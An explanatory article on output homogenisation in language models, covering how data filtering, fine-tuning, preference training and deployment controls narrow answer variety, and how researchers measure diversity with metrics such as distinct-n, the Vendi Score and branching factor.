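# How alignment requirements and content filters make AI-generated content more alike

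## What homogenisation means and where a model's outputs can be narrowed

In research on generative AI, homogenisation means a fall in the variety of the content models produce. The term covers a chatbot that returns nearly the same poem each time someone asks for one, different chatbots that give similar answers, and essays that become more alike when their writers all use AI help. Most of the research concerns large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

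Alignment tuning, which trains a model to prefer some answers to others, is one suspected cause of homogenisation. Another is content filters, which remove material from the text a model learns from, or block and replace messages in a conversation. Some governments also legally require answers to reflect certain values or official positions.

### The same question, asked twenty times

A language model defines a probability distribution over texts. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software draws a token according to those odds, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

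P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

A model's output distribution is the set of probabilities of all possible answers to one prompt. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) describes it as a tree that forks at each choice of token, with a finished text at the end of each path. The tree includes the courteous assistant replies that users know, as well as refusals and gibberish. Each reply follows only one path, so researchers give a model the same prompt many times and compare the results.

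Suppose a voter asks what a city should do about rising rents, and there are ten reasonable answers, such as loosening zoning rules, capping rent increases, building public housing or leaving the market alone. If a model gives each answer a probability of 10 per cent, twenty samples will include about nine of the ten on average. If it gives one answer 91 per cent and the others 1 per cent each, twenty samples will include fewer than three on average. The second model can still produce all ten answers, but most users ask once, and about nine in ten of them will get the same one. Researchers call this concentration mode collapse, a term they borrowed from work on an earlier kind of generative model and now use loosely.

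### From web page to answer

Outsiders rarely see the whole process of building a commercial model. But Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the data, code and intermediate versions for every stage of building the Olmo 3 models, a mid-sized family from the Allen Institute for AI. Commercial developers may choose differently at each step, but the steps are broadly familiar.

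**Choosing the data.** The Olmo team began with 252.6 billion web documents. A blocklist removed spam and adult sites, further rules removed pages that were too short, too long or too repetitive, and a language classifier kept only pages with English text. That left 38.8 billion documents, and removing duplicates reduced them to 9.7 billion, under 4 per cent of the original. Much of the removed material was junk or copies, so the figure greatly overstates the loss of ideas. But the English-only rule does remove ideas, such as German-language arguments about Vienna's public housing, which bear directly on the rent question.

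The team then scored the surviving pages for quality, using a classifier trained with chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations as examples of good text. Pages could be repeated in the training mix or left out depending on their score. In one illustration of the method, the top 5 per cent appears seven times and the bottom 40 per cent is removed. Such a cut might well remove a tenants' forum full of slang. Quality scores can also skew the mix by subject. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) found that one widely used classifier probably favours well-written prose over program code.

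**Base training.** The model next learns to predict this text, token by token, and becomes a base model that reflects the text's emphases. If English-language writing on rents dwells on zoning and rent caps and seldom mentions land taxes, the model will favour the same topics. Rios-Sialer notes that generative models tend to exaggerate the dominant patterns in their data. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that much of the sameness people attribute to alignment is already latent in the base model. In practice, the training stages also overlap. Olmo 3's base model had some instruction-and-answer text in the last part of its training, before any official tuning began.

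**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT).** A base model asked for the capital of France may continue with another quiz question, an example from Timoneda's *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026). In SFT, developers train the model on prompts paired with approved answers, and as few as a thousand good pairs can teach it to respond as an assistant. The training makes the approved answers more probable. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) points out that when each prompt has only one approved answer, a model gets the best possible score by giving that answer every time. So if the examples include one reply about rents, and it recommends zoning reform in five bullet points, both the recommendation and the bullet points become more likely. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes part of the loss of diversity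 to small, curated training sets, from which models learn the dominant patterns and neglect the rare ones.

The source of the approved answers can also narrow a model's outputs. For Olmo 3 Think, the version that writes out its reasoning before it answers, two other language models supplied the answers to about 2.3 million training examples. The team also discarded examples whose reasoning contained too many Chinese characters or too much of what it called "Chinese political values". The second criterion filters by viewpoint, although the clean-up was otherwise technical.

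**Preference training.** The model learns from comparisons between answers. In the classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several answers to each prompt, a second model learns to predict their rankings as a numerical reward, and the assistant is trained to get a high reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses similar comparisons without the separate reward model. A KL penalty limits how far the assistant moves from its starting point, and a larger coefficient β keeps it closer.

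Developers write rules for what counts as a better answer. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes one such document as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Raters also use their own judgment, and they disagree. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that RLHF then greatly over-represents the majority's preference. Even when a person hardly cares which of two synonyms a sentence uses, the optimal tuned model would use the same one nearly every time. A modest majority of raters who like the zoning answer could therefore make the rent cap and voucher answers rare, even if no one judged them bad.

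Some preference data involves no human opinion. The Olmo 3 Think team paired answers from a large model with answers from a much smaller model of the same family, and trained Olmo to prefer the large model's answers. This improves reasoning but also rewards one model's habits across 200,000 prompts.

The **reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** stage rewards answers that a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code. A model can stop using a second or third correct method, because the reliable one it already favours earns the same reward. The rent question has no answer to check, so RLVR affects it only indirectly. However, Olmo 3's version also includes general chat, where another language model scores the replies, and it drops the KL penalty.

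**Deployment.** Developers add further controls to the finished model. A system prompt, a standing instruction that users usually do not see, might call for neutrality on political matters, so that the model gives one cautious overview instead of the ten rent policies. An input classifier can block the question before it reaches the model, and an output filter can alter or replace the reply. None of these controls changes the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), so the other answers remain in the distribution even though users cannot reach them. Timoneda observes that outsiders usually cannot tell which step produced a given behaviour.

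### Levels and kinds of variety

One model's outputs can be varied even when different models produce the same range of outputs, and models can differ from each other even when each one repeats itself. If ten companies each sold an assistant with one fixed answer about rents, different from the others', no assistant would vary its answer but the market would still offer ten policies. If every assistant instead spread its replies evenly over those ten policies, users would get the same mix from any of them. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported sameness both within and between models for open-ended requests such as metaphors about time. The size of the effect is in dispute. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the comparison was with answers to unrelated prompts, since any two replies about rents will resemble each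 other more than either resembles a recipe. Their criticism does not account for all of the excess similarity.

The third level is what people produce with these tools. Writers edit, reject and combine suggestions, so a repetitive model need not make their work repetitive. However, *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) cites an experiment in which essays written with an aligned model were less varied than essays written with a base model. According to the same review, aligned models often combine several perspectives in one long reply, which makes it harder to measure variety by counting answers. If twenty near-identical replies each list all ten rent policies, every reader sees the whole range even though the set is repetitive.

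It also matters whether wording, ideas or viewpoints vary, because one can vary without the others. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, 2026) compared the Olmo 3 base model with the finished Think version on creative-writing prompts. A score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while a score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Distinct ideas can also share a viewpoint. A model might propose public housing, rent caps, vouchers and a tax on empty homes, but never suggest that the city leave the market alone.

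Dierking and colleagues distinguish an assistant's default viewpoint from its steerability, a difference that repeated sampling of a neutral prompt cannot reveal. For example, an assistant may recommend a recipe with meat by default but switch easily when it learns that the user is vegan. A narrow default does limited harm if a user who asks for the best case for rent caps still gets a faithful one, but it does more harm if the assistant no longer makes that case properly.

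Refusals need to be counted separately, because twenty identical refusals would look extremely uniform while containing no position on rents. In 7,500 scripted conversations with six deployed assistants, Timoneda recorded whether a system took a position separately from which position it took. The scripted users differed only in a randomly assigned political identity. Timoneda counts any reply that takes no side as a refusal, a wider definition than most. On abortion, GPT took a position with every user and mirrored their views, Gemma took no position with anyone, and Claude took one with strongly conservative users 35 per cent of the time and with almost nobody else. Every system went along with the user when the topic was pineapple on pizza, which suggests that the refusals on abortion reflect policy rather than incapacity. A single bias score that excluded refusals would miss most of this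 pattern.

### Narrowing that developers intend

A base model's replies about rents would include invented statistics, abuse directed at landlords and off-topic text. Tuning makes all of these rarer, which lowers the diversity score in a way developers want. Dierking and colleagues describe narrowing as the purpose of post-training, meaning all the tuning that follows base training. However, the same tuning also makes legitimate alternatives less likely.

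When a program can check answers, researchers can separate real narrowing from the variety lost by removing mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues compared the variety among all of a model's answers with the variety among only the correct ones. On a test of following precise instructions, 83 per cent of the lost variety was still missing when they looked only at correct answers, so most of the loss was real narrowing. On a set of short programming problems, the share was 38 per cent, and the rest of the loss came from the removal of mistakes. An overall figure for lost variety can therefore reflect different mixes of the two effects on different tasks.

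No program can do this for the rent question, because someone has to decide which answers belong among the ten, and people with different views on housing will disagree about that.

### When sameness is a merit

Dhingra's framework first asks whether variety is welcome at all. It sorts tasks by their aim into four contexts, which give the paper its title. The examples in the last column apply the framework to rents.

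| Context | Aim | Variation between answers | In the rent question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic ("madness") | Correct facts and reasoning | A fault: some answers must be wrong | The city's median rent last year should come out the same every time |
| Interactional ("magic") | Usefulness and novelty | A merit | A brainstorming session should turn up many of the ten policies |
| Societal ("sin") | Fair representation | A merit: sameness erases groups | Tenants, owners and people priced out of the city should all appear |
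| Safety ("heaven") | Robust limits on harm | A fault: one lapse is a failure | No answer should encourage attacks on landlords |

One prompt can fall under several contexts at once. In Dhingra's example of a patient who asks how to manage severe chronic pain, the model should always give the same information on drug interactions and refuse to suggest dangerous doses, but it should offer a wide range of treatments.

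Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) sort tasks more finely, into eight kinds, in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has one right answer, while "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many. Answers to a mathematics problem should vary in method but reach the same result. Answers to requests for advice or opinions, such as the rent question, should vary in the views they express. In a small study with 22 annotators, those given these task-specific definitions and those given only a general one largely agreed on which pairs of answers differed meaningfully, so the categories seem to match ordinary judgment.

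Neither scheme includes a rule for what to do when the aims conflict. They do conflict in training, because an adjustment made for one purpose also shifts the distribution of the model's outputs for every other purpose. For example, Dhingra cites reward models, trained with safety in mind, that give lower scores to text in African American English.

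## How the diversity of generated content is measured

To measure diversity, researchers must decide when two answers count as different, then reduce many comparisons to one figure. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, divide diversity into three components, following a scheme that draws on ecology and economics. Variety is the number of kinds present, balance is how evenly the items fall among them, and disparity is how much the kinds differ. Twenty answers about rising rents, for example, have more variety if they cover ten policies rather than three, more balance if they are spread evenly across those policies rather than mostly favouring zoning reform, and more disparity if they range from public housing to full deregulation rather than only comparing two sizes of voucher. None of the 21 measures that Su and colleagues tested responded to one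 component alone, so each score mixes components in proportions that depend on its formula.

### Unique word sequences

The simplest scores compare wording. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, so "cap the rent" is a 3-gram. Distinct-n pools all the answers in a sample and divides the number of different n-grams, N, by the total number, C:

distinct-n = N ÷ C

A sample with 400 two-word sequences, 300 of them different, has a distinct-2 of 0.75. The ratio falls as texts get longer, because writers keep reusing common words. Psychologists met the same problem decades ago when they studied children's speech: the more a child said, the lower the score. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, proposed a correction called expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD). It divides by the number of different tokens that C random draws would produce.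 If the vocabulary has V tokens, all equally likely, a given token is still missing after C draws with probability ((V − 1)/V)^C. Hence:

EAD = N ÷ (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

For ten dialogue systems, Expectation-Adjusted Distinct (EAD) matched crowdworkers' diversity ratings better than the original Distinct score did. The rank correlation with those ratings rose from 0.42 to 0.62 on everyday conversations, but only from 0.62 to 0.65 on film subtitles. EAD is calculated as if all words were equally likely, which is far from true of real text, and on Twitter data it still fell as text length increased.

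The correction also has little effect on small samples. With the 30,522-token vocabulary that Liu and colleagues used, it reduces the denominator from 1,000 to 984 for 1,000 tokens of text, and from 100,000 to about 29,400 for 100,000 tokens. Sixteen short replies to one prompt are near the low end of that range, so length can still distort the result.

Self-BLEU compares answers in pairs. BLEU is a score from machine translation that measures how many n-grams a translation shares with a reference text. Self-BLEU treats the other answers in the sample as the references:

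self-BLEU = average of BLEU(answer i, answer j) over all pairs

High values mean repetition, so researchers often subtract the score from 1.

None of these scores measures meaning. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) compares two sets of sentences containing the words walk, dog, take, park and couple. One set described the same walk four times in slightly different words. The other included a couple who left the dog behind. One minus self-BLEU, where a higher score indicates more diversity, was 0.59 for the paraphrases and 0.49 for the set with more ideas. Scrambling the word order of ordinary sentences raised the average score from 0.80 to 0.97.

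Distinct-n and EAD also do not separate repetition between answers from repetition within one, because they pool the text. Ten different stories will score low if each keeps repeating a phrase. Karouzos and colleagues used EAD for the wording score that rose in their Olmo 3 comparison. Base models are prone to this kind of repetition, which may explain part of the rise.

### Distance and contradiction

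An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, which serves as its position in a space where texts with similar meanings should lie close together. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two positions, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Mean pairwise distance averages over all pairs of answers, with e standing for an answer's embedding:

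D = 1 − average of cos(e_i, e_j) over all pairs

This is the meaning score that fell in the same Olmo 3 comparison.

Friedman and Dieng (2022) point out in *The Vendi Score* that the average difference between pairs of answers, D, becomes less sensitive as variety grows. In a large sample split evenly among m unrelated ideas, two randomly chosen answers differ with probability 1 − 1/m. Going from two ideas to four therefore raises D from 0.50 to 0.75, while going from ten to twenty raises it only from 0.90 to 0.95.

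Embeddings can also place opposite positions close together, because "the city should cap rents" and "the city should not cap rents" are about the same thing. A contradiction score addresses this with an inference classifier, a model that estimates whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair:

s(i, j) = P(entails) − P(contradicts), averaged over both orders

D_NLI = 1 − average of s(i, j) over all pairs

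The result is near 0 when the answers imply each other and near 1 when they are logically unconnected. Above 1, contradictions outweigh entailments.

These classifiers were trained on single sentences, so Karouzos and colleagues compare two replies sentence by sentence, matching the first with the first and the second with the second. Two replies that make the same points in a different order can therefore look unrelated. The score also fails to distinguish compatible proposals from unrelated ones. Vouchers and public housing neither imply nor exclude each other, so a set of such policies scores about 1, as would a set of unrelated recipes. A score above 1 shows that answers conflict, but not why. On contested questions, Karouzos and colleagues could not determine whether one model's contradictions reflected a real range of positions or incoherence.

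### Counting distinct answers

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two answers as different only if someone who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with new character names would not qualify.

The team labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. On the remaining 100, it agreed with the human labels 79 per cent of the time. To score a model, they draw ten answers to a prompt, each in a fresh conversation, and sort them one at a time. The program compares each new answer with a random member of every existing group. It puts the answer in the first group that matches, or starts a new group if none does. The score is the number of groups:

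distinct_k = number of groups among k answers

A companion score adds quality. It assumes that after each answer the user asks for another with probability p, set at 0.8, and that repeats are worth nothing:

utility_k = (1 − p)/(1 − p^k) × Σ p^(i−1) × new_i × u_i

Here new_i is 1 if answer i starts a new group and 0 otherwise, and u_i is the answer's quality, which a reward model estimates on a scale from 1 to 10. A model that gives the same perfect answer ten times scores about 2.2 out of 10. If the second answer is different and equally good, and the rest are repeats, the score is about 4.0.

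The number of groups doesn't show how evenly the answers are divided among them. Nine answers about zoning and one about a rent cap make two groups, and so do five of each. Classifier errors can also inflate the count. If the classifier wrongly separated one in five pairs that mean the same thing, and its errors were independent, ten answers with one meaning would form about two groups on average. Such errors are probably rarer when the answers are nearly word-for-word copies, but small differences between models with low counts still deserve little weight.

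The classifier also depends on its training material. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes a separate classifier for solutions to mathematics problems, because NoveltyBench covers only prompts without a checkable answer. The paper also includes instructions for a language model to judge whether a second response would give the reader substantially new information.

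### The Vendi Score, worked by hand

Ecologists measure a habitat's diversity by its effective number of species. A wood with ten species in equal numbers has an effective number of ten, and the figure drops towards one as a single species takes over. Friedman and Dieng adapted this measure to collections without predefined categories, using only the similarity between each pair of items.

Their method puts the similarities of n answers into a table K with n rows and n columns, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. It divides every entry by n and finds the eigenvalues, λ, of the result. These are numbers that add up to 1 and, roughly, give the share of the sample in each independent group. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

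Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i)

Suppose a model answers the rent question four times, recommending zoning reform in identical words three times and something unrelated once. The table is:

```
1 1 1 0
1 1 1 0
1 1 1 0
0 0 0 1
```

Dividing the similarity matrix by four gives the block of three identical answers eigenvalues of 0.75, 0 and 0, and the unrelated answer an eigenvalue of 0.25. The entropy is 0.75 × 0.288 + 0.25 × 1.386 = 0.562, and exp(0.562) is about 1.75. Three of the six pairs are identical and three are unrelated, so the mean pairwise distance is 0.5.

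| Four answers | Non-zero eigenvalues | Vendi Score | Mean pairwise distance | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| Three identical, one unrelated | 0.75, 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Two identical pairs | 0.5, 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.67 | 2 |
| All unrelated | 0.25 four times | 4.00 | 1.00 | 4 |

The two middle rows have the same number of groups, even though the two answers are split 75/25 in the first and 50/50 in the second. The other two scores differ between these rows, and the Vendi Score expresses the difference in units that a reader can interpret.

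Because real answers are always somewhat related, the Vendi Score's "effective number of answers" can be lower than the number of ideas a reader would find in the sample. For example, if ten replies each recommend a different housing policy, an embedding model might still give every pair a similarity of 0.8 because all ten are about rents. The Vendi Score would then be only 2.4. With a different embedding model that puts the similarity at 0.6, the same replies would score 4.2. Comparisons between two sets of answers are therefore safer when the same embedding model scored both.

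*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalises the formula to a family of scores with an adjustable order, q. Lower orders give rare answers more weight relative to the dominant one, so they suit a researcher worried about lost minority answers. For the three-and-one sample, the score is 1.87 at q = 0.5, 1.75 at the usual q = 1, and 1.33 when q is infinite.

The calculation does not measure quality. Four completely dissimilar strings of gibberish would score 4. Friedman and Dieng advise using a separate quality measure alongside the score.

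### Branching inside the model

The scores so far need only finished texts. Researchers with access to a model's token probabilities can measure the concentration of the output distribution more directly. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, use the branching factor, which is the exponential of the average entropy per token:

B = exp(H ÷ N)

The effective number of choices at a typical step is B = exp(H/N), where H is the entropy, in nats, of the whole output distribution for a prompt and N is the length in tokens. This corresponds to a tree that forks into B equal branches at each of N steps and so has B^N endpoints. Ten tokens allow 1,024 equally likely texts when B is 2, but only about six when B is 1.2.

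No one can compute the probability of every possible text, so Yang and colleagues estimate the entropy from 50 sampled outputs per prompt. For short outputs, they calculate the entropy of the next-token probabilities at each step and average it. For long outputs, they average the negative log-probability of the tokens the model drew, which takes less computation and converges to the same value as the text gets longer. Perplexity, a better-known statistic with a similar formula, typically measures how well a model predicts text from a reference collection rather than how varied its own outputs are.

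The branching factor measures variety in tokens rather than in ideas. Suppose a model picks one of ten equally likely rent policies with its first token and then produces a fixed 200-token text for that policy. Its branching factor is 10^(1/200), or about 1.01. A second model always recommends zoning reform but chooses between two equally likely tokens at every step, so it scores higher, with a branching factor of 2, even though it recommends only one policy.

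### Comparison with a population

A model's opinions can be varied and still differ greatly from the public's, so researchers compare the distribution of its answers with survey results. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) uses two distance measures for this, depending on the kind of question.

When the options have an order, Jo uses the Wasserstein distance. This is the average number of steps that answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other:

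W = Σ |F_model(k) − F_people(k)|

F(k) is the share of answers at or below position k, and the formula assumes that adjacent answers are one step apart. One of Jo's examples is a US survey question on how much priority the federal government should give to education spending. About 54 per cent chose "a top priority", 34 per cent "important, but not a top priority", 8 per cent "a lower priority" and 4 per cent "should not be done". A model that always chose the first option would be 0.62 steps from the public, and one that always chose the last would be 2.38 steps away.

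Open answers have no order, so Jo uses total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences in probability:

TV = ½ Σ |P_model(y) − P_people(y)|

The measure runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. It treats every mismatch as equally serious, so "umbrella" and "parasol" would count as having no overlap unless similar answers were grouped first. Jo therefore generates 100 answers to each question and clusters them by meaning before making the comparison.

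These distances do not measure variety itself. If 95 per cent of the public agrees on something, a model that matches public opinion perfectly will hardly vary at all. The result also depends on whose opinions serve as the reference, which is a political choice when a company sells one assistant in a hundred countries. But comparing a model with a population does show which views are missing. Karouzos and colleagues say their text-based scores cannot show this, because a model could keep a wide statistical spread after losing some viewpoints, or look collapsed while keeping the ones that matter most.

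### Variety among correct answers

To separate real narrowing from the removal of mistakes, Karouzos and colleagues use quality-filtered diversity. They calculate the same score twice, once for all the answers to a prompt (D_all) and once for the correct ones only (D_correct). To see how much of a loss is real narrowing, researchers compare the two before and after tuning:

share of real narrowing = fall in D_correct ÷ fall in D_all

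Suppose tuning lowers the diversity score for all answers from 0.40 to 0.20, and the score for correct answers from 0.30 to 0.15. The score falls by 0.15 for correct answers and 0.20 for all answers, so 75 per cent of the overall fall is a real loss of diversity.

The filter needs at least two correct answers per prompt, so a weak model's score comes disproportionately from the questions that are easy for it. Models also differ in how many correct answers they give. On a set of school mathematics problems, the Olmo 3 base model got about 8.5 of 16 attempts right and the tuned versions got about 15. A Vendi Score cannot exceed the number of answers, so the tuned versions' maximum possible score is higher. Mean pairwise distance does not have this problem, which is a reason to prefer it here despite its other faults.

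### What spoils a comparison

Length affects the average branching factor as well as the n-gram scores. Yang and colleagues found that models usually become more predictable as a text goes on, so a longer answer tends to have a lower average than a shorter one, even if their openings were equally unpredictable.

**Temperature** (T) is a setting that controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens when it draws each one. The software raises every token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1, the probabilities stay as the model computed them. At T = 0.6, a choice between two tokens at 70 and 30 per cent becomes 80 and 20, and a similar shift happens at every step of the text. NoveltyBench uses a temperature of 1. Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6 for every model, although the Olmo team recommends 1.0 for the base model. Using the same temperature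 for every model makes the comparison between versions fairer, but the absolute scores from the two projects are not comparable because their temperatures differ.

**The number of samples** matters most when diversity is measured by counting different answers. The model in the earlier rent example gives one answer 91 per cent of the time and nine others 1 per cent each. It produces an average of 2.6 different answers in 20 attempts and 6.7 in 100. Its underlying effective number of answers, treating the ten as wholly different, is about 1.65 regardless of the number of attempts. Estimates of an effective number also need a reasonably large sample, but they settle on a fixed value, while a count keeps rising until every answer has appeared.

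**Prompt format** complicates studies of alignment. Assistants are trained to use a chat template, fixed markers that separate the user's words from the reply, but base models have usually never learned one. When tuned models are given their official templates, as in the study by Yang and colleagues, comparing them with a base model changes the format as well as the training. Karouzos and colleagues cite research which found that chat templates reduce diversity by themselves. Results also depend on whether the prompt includes the model's earlier answers. Making a request in ten new conversations tests what ten users would get, while making it ten times in one conversation tests whether a single persistent user could find the alternatives.

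**The choice of embedding** can change which set of texts looks more varied. Su and colleagues built collections of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, changing one component at a time, such as the number of topics (from 10 to 50), and tested whether each measure ranked the collections correctly. With one popular embedding model, mean pairwise distance did poorly on both variety and balance. With a second, it did reasonably well on both, and with a third, it did well on balance but poorly on variety. A model trained to capture style was no use for measuring differences in meaning.

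One study of diversity measures recommends against using mean pairwise distance, the most common measure of this type. It recommends Graph Entropy, which calculates an entropy from a network built over the texts, followed by the Vendi Score. Their average correlations with the correct order were 0.88 and 0.77, respectively. This is good evidence for large collections of sentences, but the ranking may not hold for sixteen long replies to one prompt.

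### How well the scores match human judgement

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, tested diversity measures directly. They asked crowdworkers to write five responses that differed as much as possible in content, then to pick one and rephrase it five times. The rephrased set varies in wording but not in content. In one such set, every reply to the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" was a way of saying "not much". A good measure should distinguish the two kinds of set. The table shows each measure's rank correlation with the correct label, where 1 is the maximum.

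| Task | Distinct-n | Sentence embeddings | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a story | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Replying to a comment | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Continuing a three-word prompt | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

Embeddings detected differences in content much better than word counts did, and people did better than either. The order reversed when Tevet and Berant varied a model's temperature instead. Distinct-n, a word-count metric, tracked temperature more closely than human raters did, which suggests that temperature mostly changes wording, not content. A study that validates its diversity metric by raising the temperature may therefore show only that the metric detects changes in wording.

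Human ratings of diversity are also difficult to use as a standard. In pilot tests, raters gave low diversity scores to varied sets of bad answers, and they struggled with sets of more than ten. Tevet and Berant addressed the first problem by asking raters to judge quality separately and then ignore it when rating diversity.

Later work has partly replaced human raters with language models. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala had GPT-4o rate sets of sentences for diversity and compared twelve metrics with its ratings. On their main dataset, embedding-based metrics agreed with GPT-4o on 72 to 81 per cent of pairs and n-gram metrics on 47 to 74 per cent. For deliberately bad sentences, some n-gram metrics agreed with it less often than chance. On a second dataset, where the task was to explain why a statement made no sense, the two kinds of metric did about equally well, so the advantage of embeddings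 depends on the task.

When the researchers asked GPT-4o which of two sets was more diverse, it picked the second set 87 per cent of the time, even though they had shuffled the order. They then had it score each set separately, and the resulting judgements matched those of individual human raters 80.6 per cent of the time. But the five raters agreed only moderately with one another (a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so their ratings are not a firm standard for judging a small difference between two scores. A large fall in several kinds of score is therefore much better evidence of homogenisation than a small fall in one. The scores must also be independent. Karouzos and colleagues note that their mean pairwise distance and Vendi Score use the same embeddings, so the two are expected to agree.

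### Why refusals need their own count

Suppose a model gives ten different answers to the rent question, each 10 per cent of the time, so the effective number of answers is 10. A new safety rule then replaces three of them with one stock refusal. The other seven answers still appear 10 per cent of the time each, and the refusal appears 30 per cent of the time. The entropy is now 7 × 0.1 × ln 10 + 0.3 × ln(1/0.3) = 1.97, so the effective number of answers falls to exp(1.97), or about 7.2.

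The effective number of replies has fallen from 10 to 7.2, but only seven of the possible replies address rents, and three users in ten get a refusal. The measure counts that refusal as another distinct reply. If the model worded its refusals in three unrelated ways, the effective number would still be 10.

The opposite error is also possible. A model that refuses nine times in ten and otherwise picks evenly among all ten policies would have an effective number of about 1.7, close to that of the model that recommends one policy 91 per cent of the time. But users of the model that usually refuses would rarely get advice, though they could hear all ten policies if they kept asking, while users of the other model would keep getting the same advice.

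Reporting both the share of replies that are refusals and the effective number among the rest avoids the confusion. In the original example, these figures are 30 per cent and 7. The researcher still has to define a refusal, since a balanced overview that takes no side is an answer under some definitions and a refusal under Timoneda's. Neither figure shows which three policies disappeared. They could be a random selection or every proposal that relies on the market, so detecting a slant requires examining the content of the seven that remain.

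## Why training toward preferred answers concentrates the output

Each stage of tuning adjusts the model's weights to raise or lower a number called the objective. For the most common objectives, a short calculation gives the output distribution that would achieve the best value. That distribution can be much narrower than the range of opinion among the people who supplied the training data.

### One approved answer per prompt

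Supervised fine-tuning lowers a loss, which for a single example is:

loss = −ln P(approved answer | prompt)

A model that gives the approved answer half the time has a loss of 0.69. At 90 per cent the loss is 0.11, and at 100 per cent it is zero. As Dierking and colleagues point out, a model therefore scores best when it always gives the approved answer.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to copy the mix of answers in its data, so the output collapses to a single answer only when the data has one answer per prompt. Suppose 100 examples share the same prompt about rents, and 70 recommend rent caps while 30 recommend zoning reform. If p is the probability of the rent-cap answer, the average loss is −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.7.

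### From a small majority to near-unanimity

Preference training starts from comparisons, which developers usually convert into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for scoring competitors by their wins and losses. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), then:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Only the gap between the rewards matters. If raters prefer A by 55 to 45, the gap is ln(55 ÷ 45), or about 0.20.

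The same gap can come from very different groups of raters. Everyone may be nearly indifferent and choose A slightly more often, or 55 per cent may firmly want A and 45 per cent firmly want B. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that the standard methods assume a single preference model even though users differ.

The model then trains to maximise:

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

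Here π is the output distribution of the model in training, and π_ref is that of the starting model, usually the one that SFT produced. KL is the average of ln[π(y) ÷ π_ref(y)] over the answers y that the model in training gives, so it is zero when the two distributions match. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away. The best possible distribution is:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z

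In the optimal distribution π*, each answer's probability is its starting probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, divided by Z. Z is the sum of these products over all answers, so the probabilities add up to 1. The proof in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) rewrites the objective as β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π. The second is never above zero and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so the objective is highest there.

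If the starting model argues for and against rent caps equally often, and raters prefer the argument in favour by 55 to 45, then after training the odds in favour of rent caps become (55 ÷ 45) raised to the power 1/β.

| β | Odds for the favoured view | Its share of answers | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 to 1 | 50% | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% | 1.99 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% | 1.44 |
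| 0.05 | 55 to 1 | 98% | 1.09 |

With β = 1, the model reproduces the raters' split. If β is lowered to 0.05, the model almost always gives the answer that a slight majority of raters prefer, even though the raters' preferences haven't changed and the reward model is accurate.

The penalty does little at low β because it shrinks in proportion to β, while the reward gain stays the same. A model that always argued for rent caps would earn 0.10 more reward on average than the even-handed starting model, and its KL would be ln 2, or 0.69. At β = 1, the penalty of 0.69 far outweighs the gain, but at β = 0.05 it is only 0.035. The optimum still stops short of arguing for rent caps 100 per cent of the time, because occasionally arguing the second view lowers the penalty by more than it lowers the reward.

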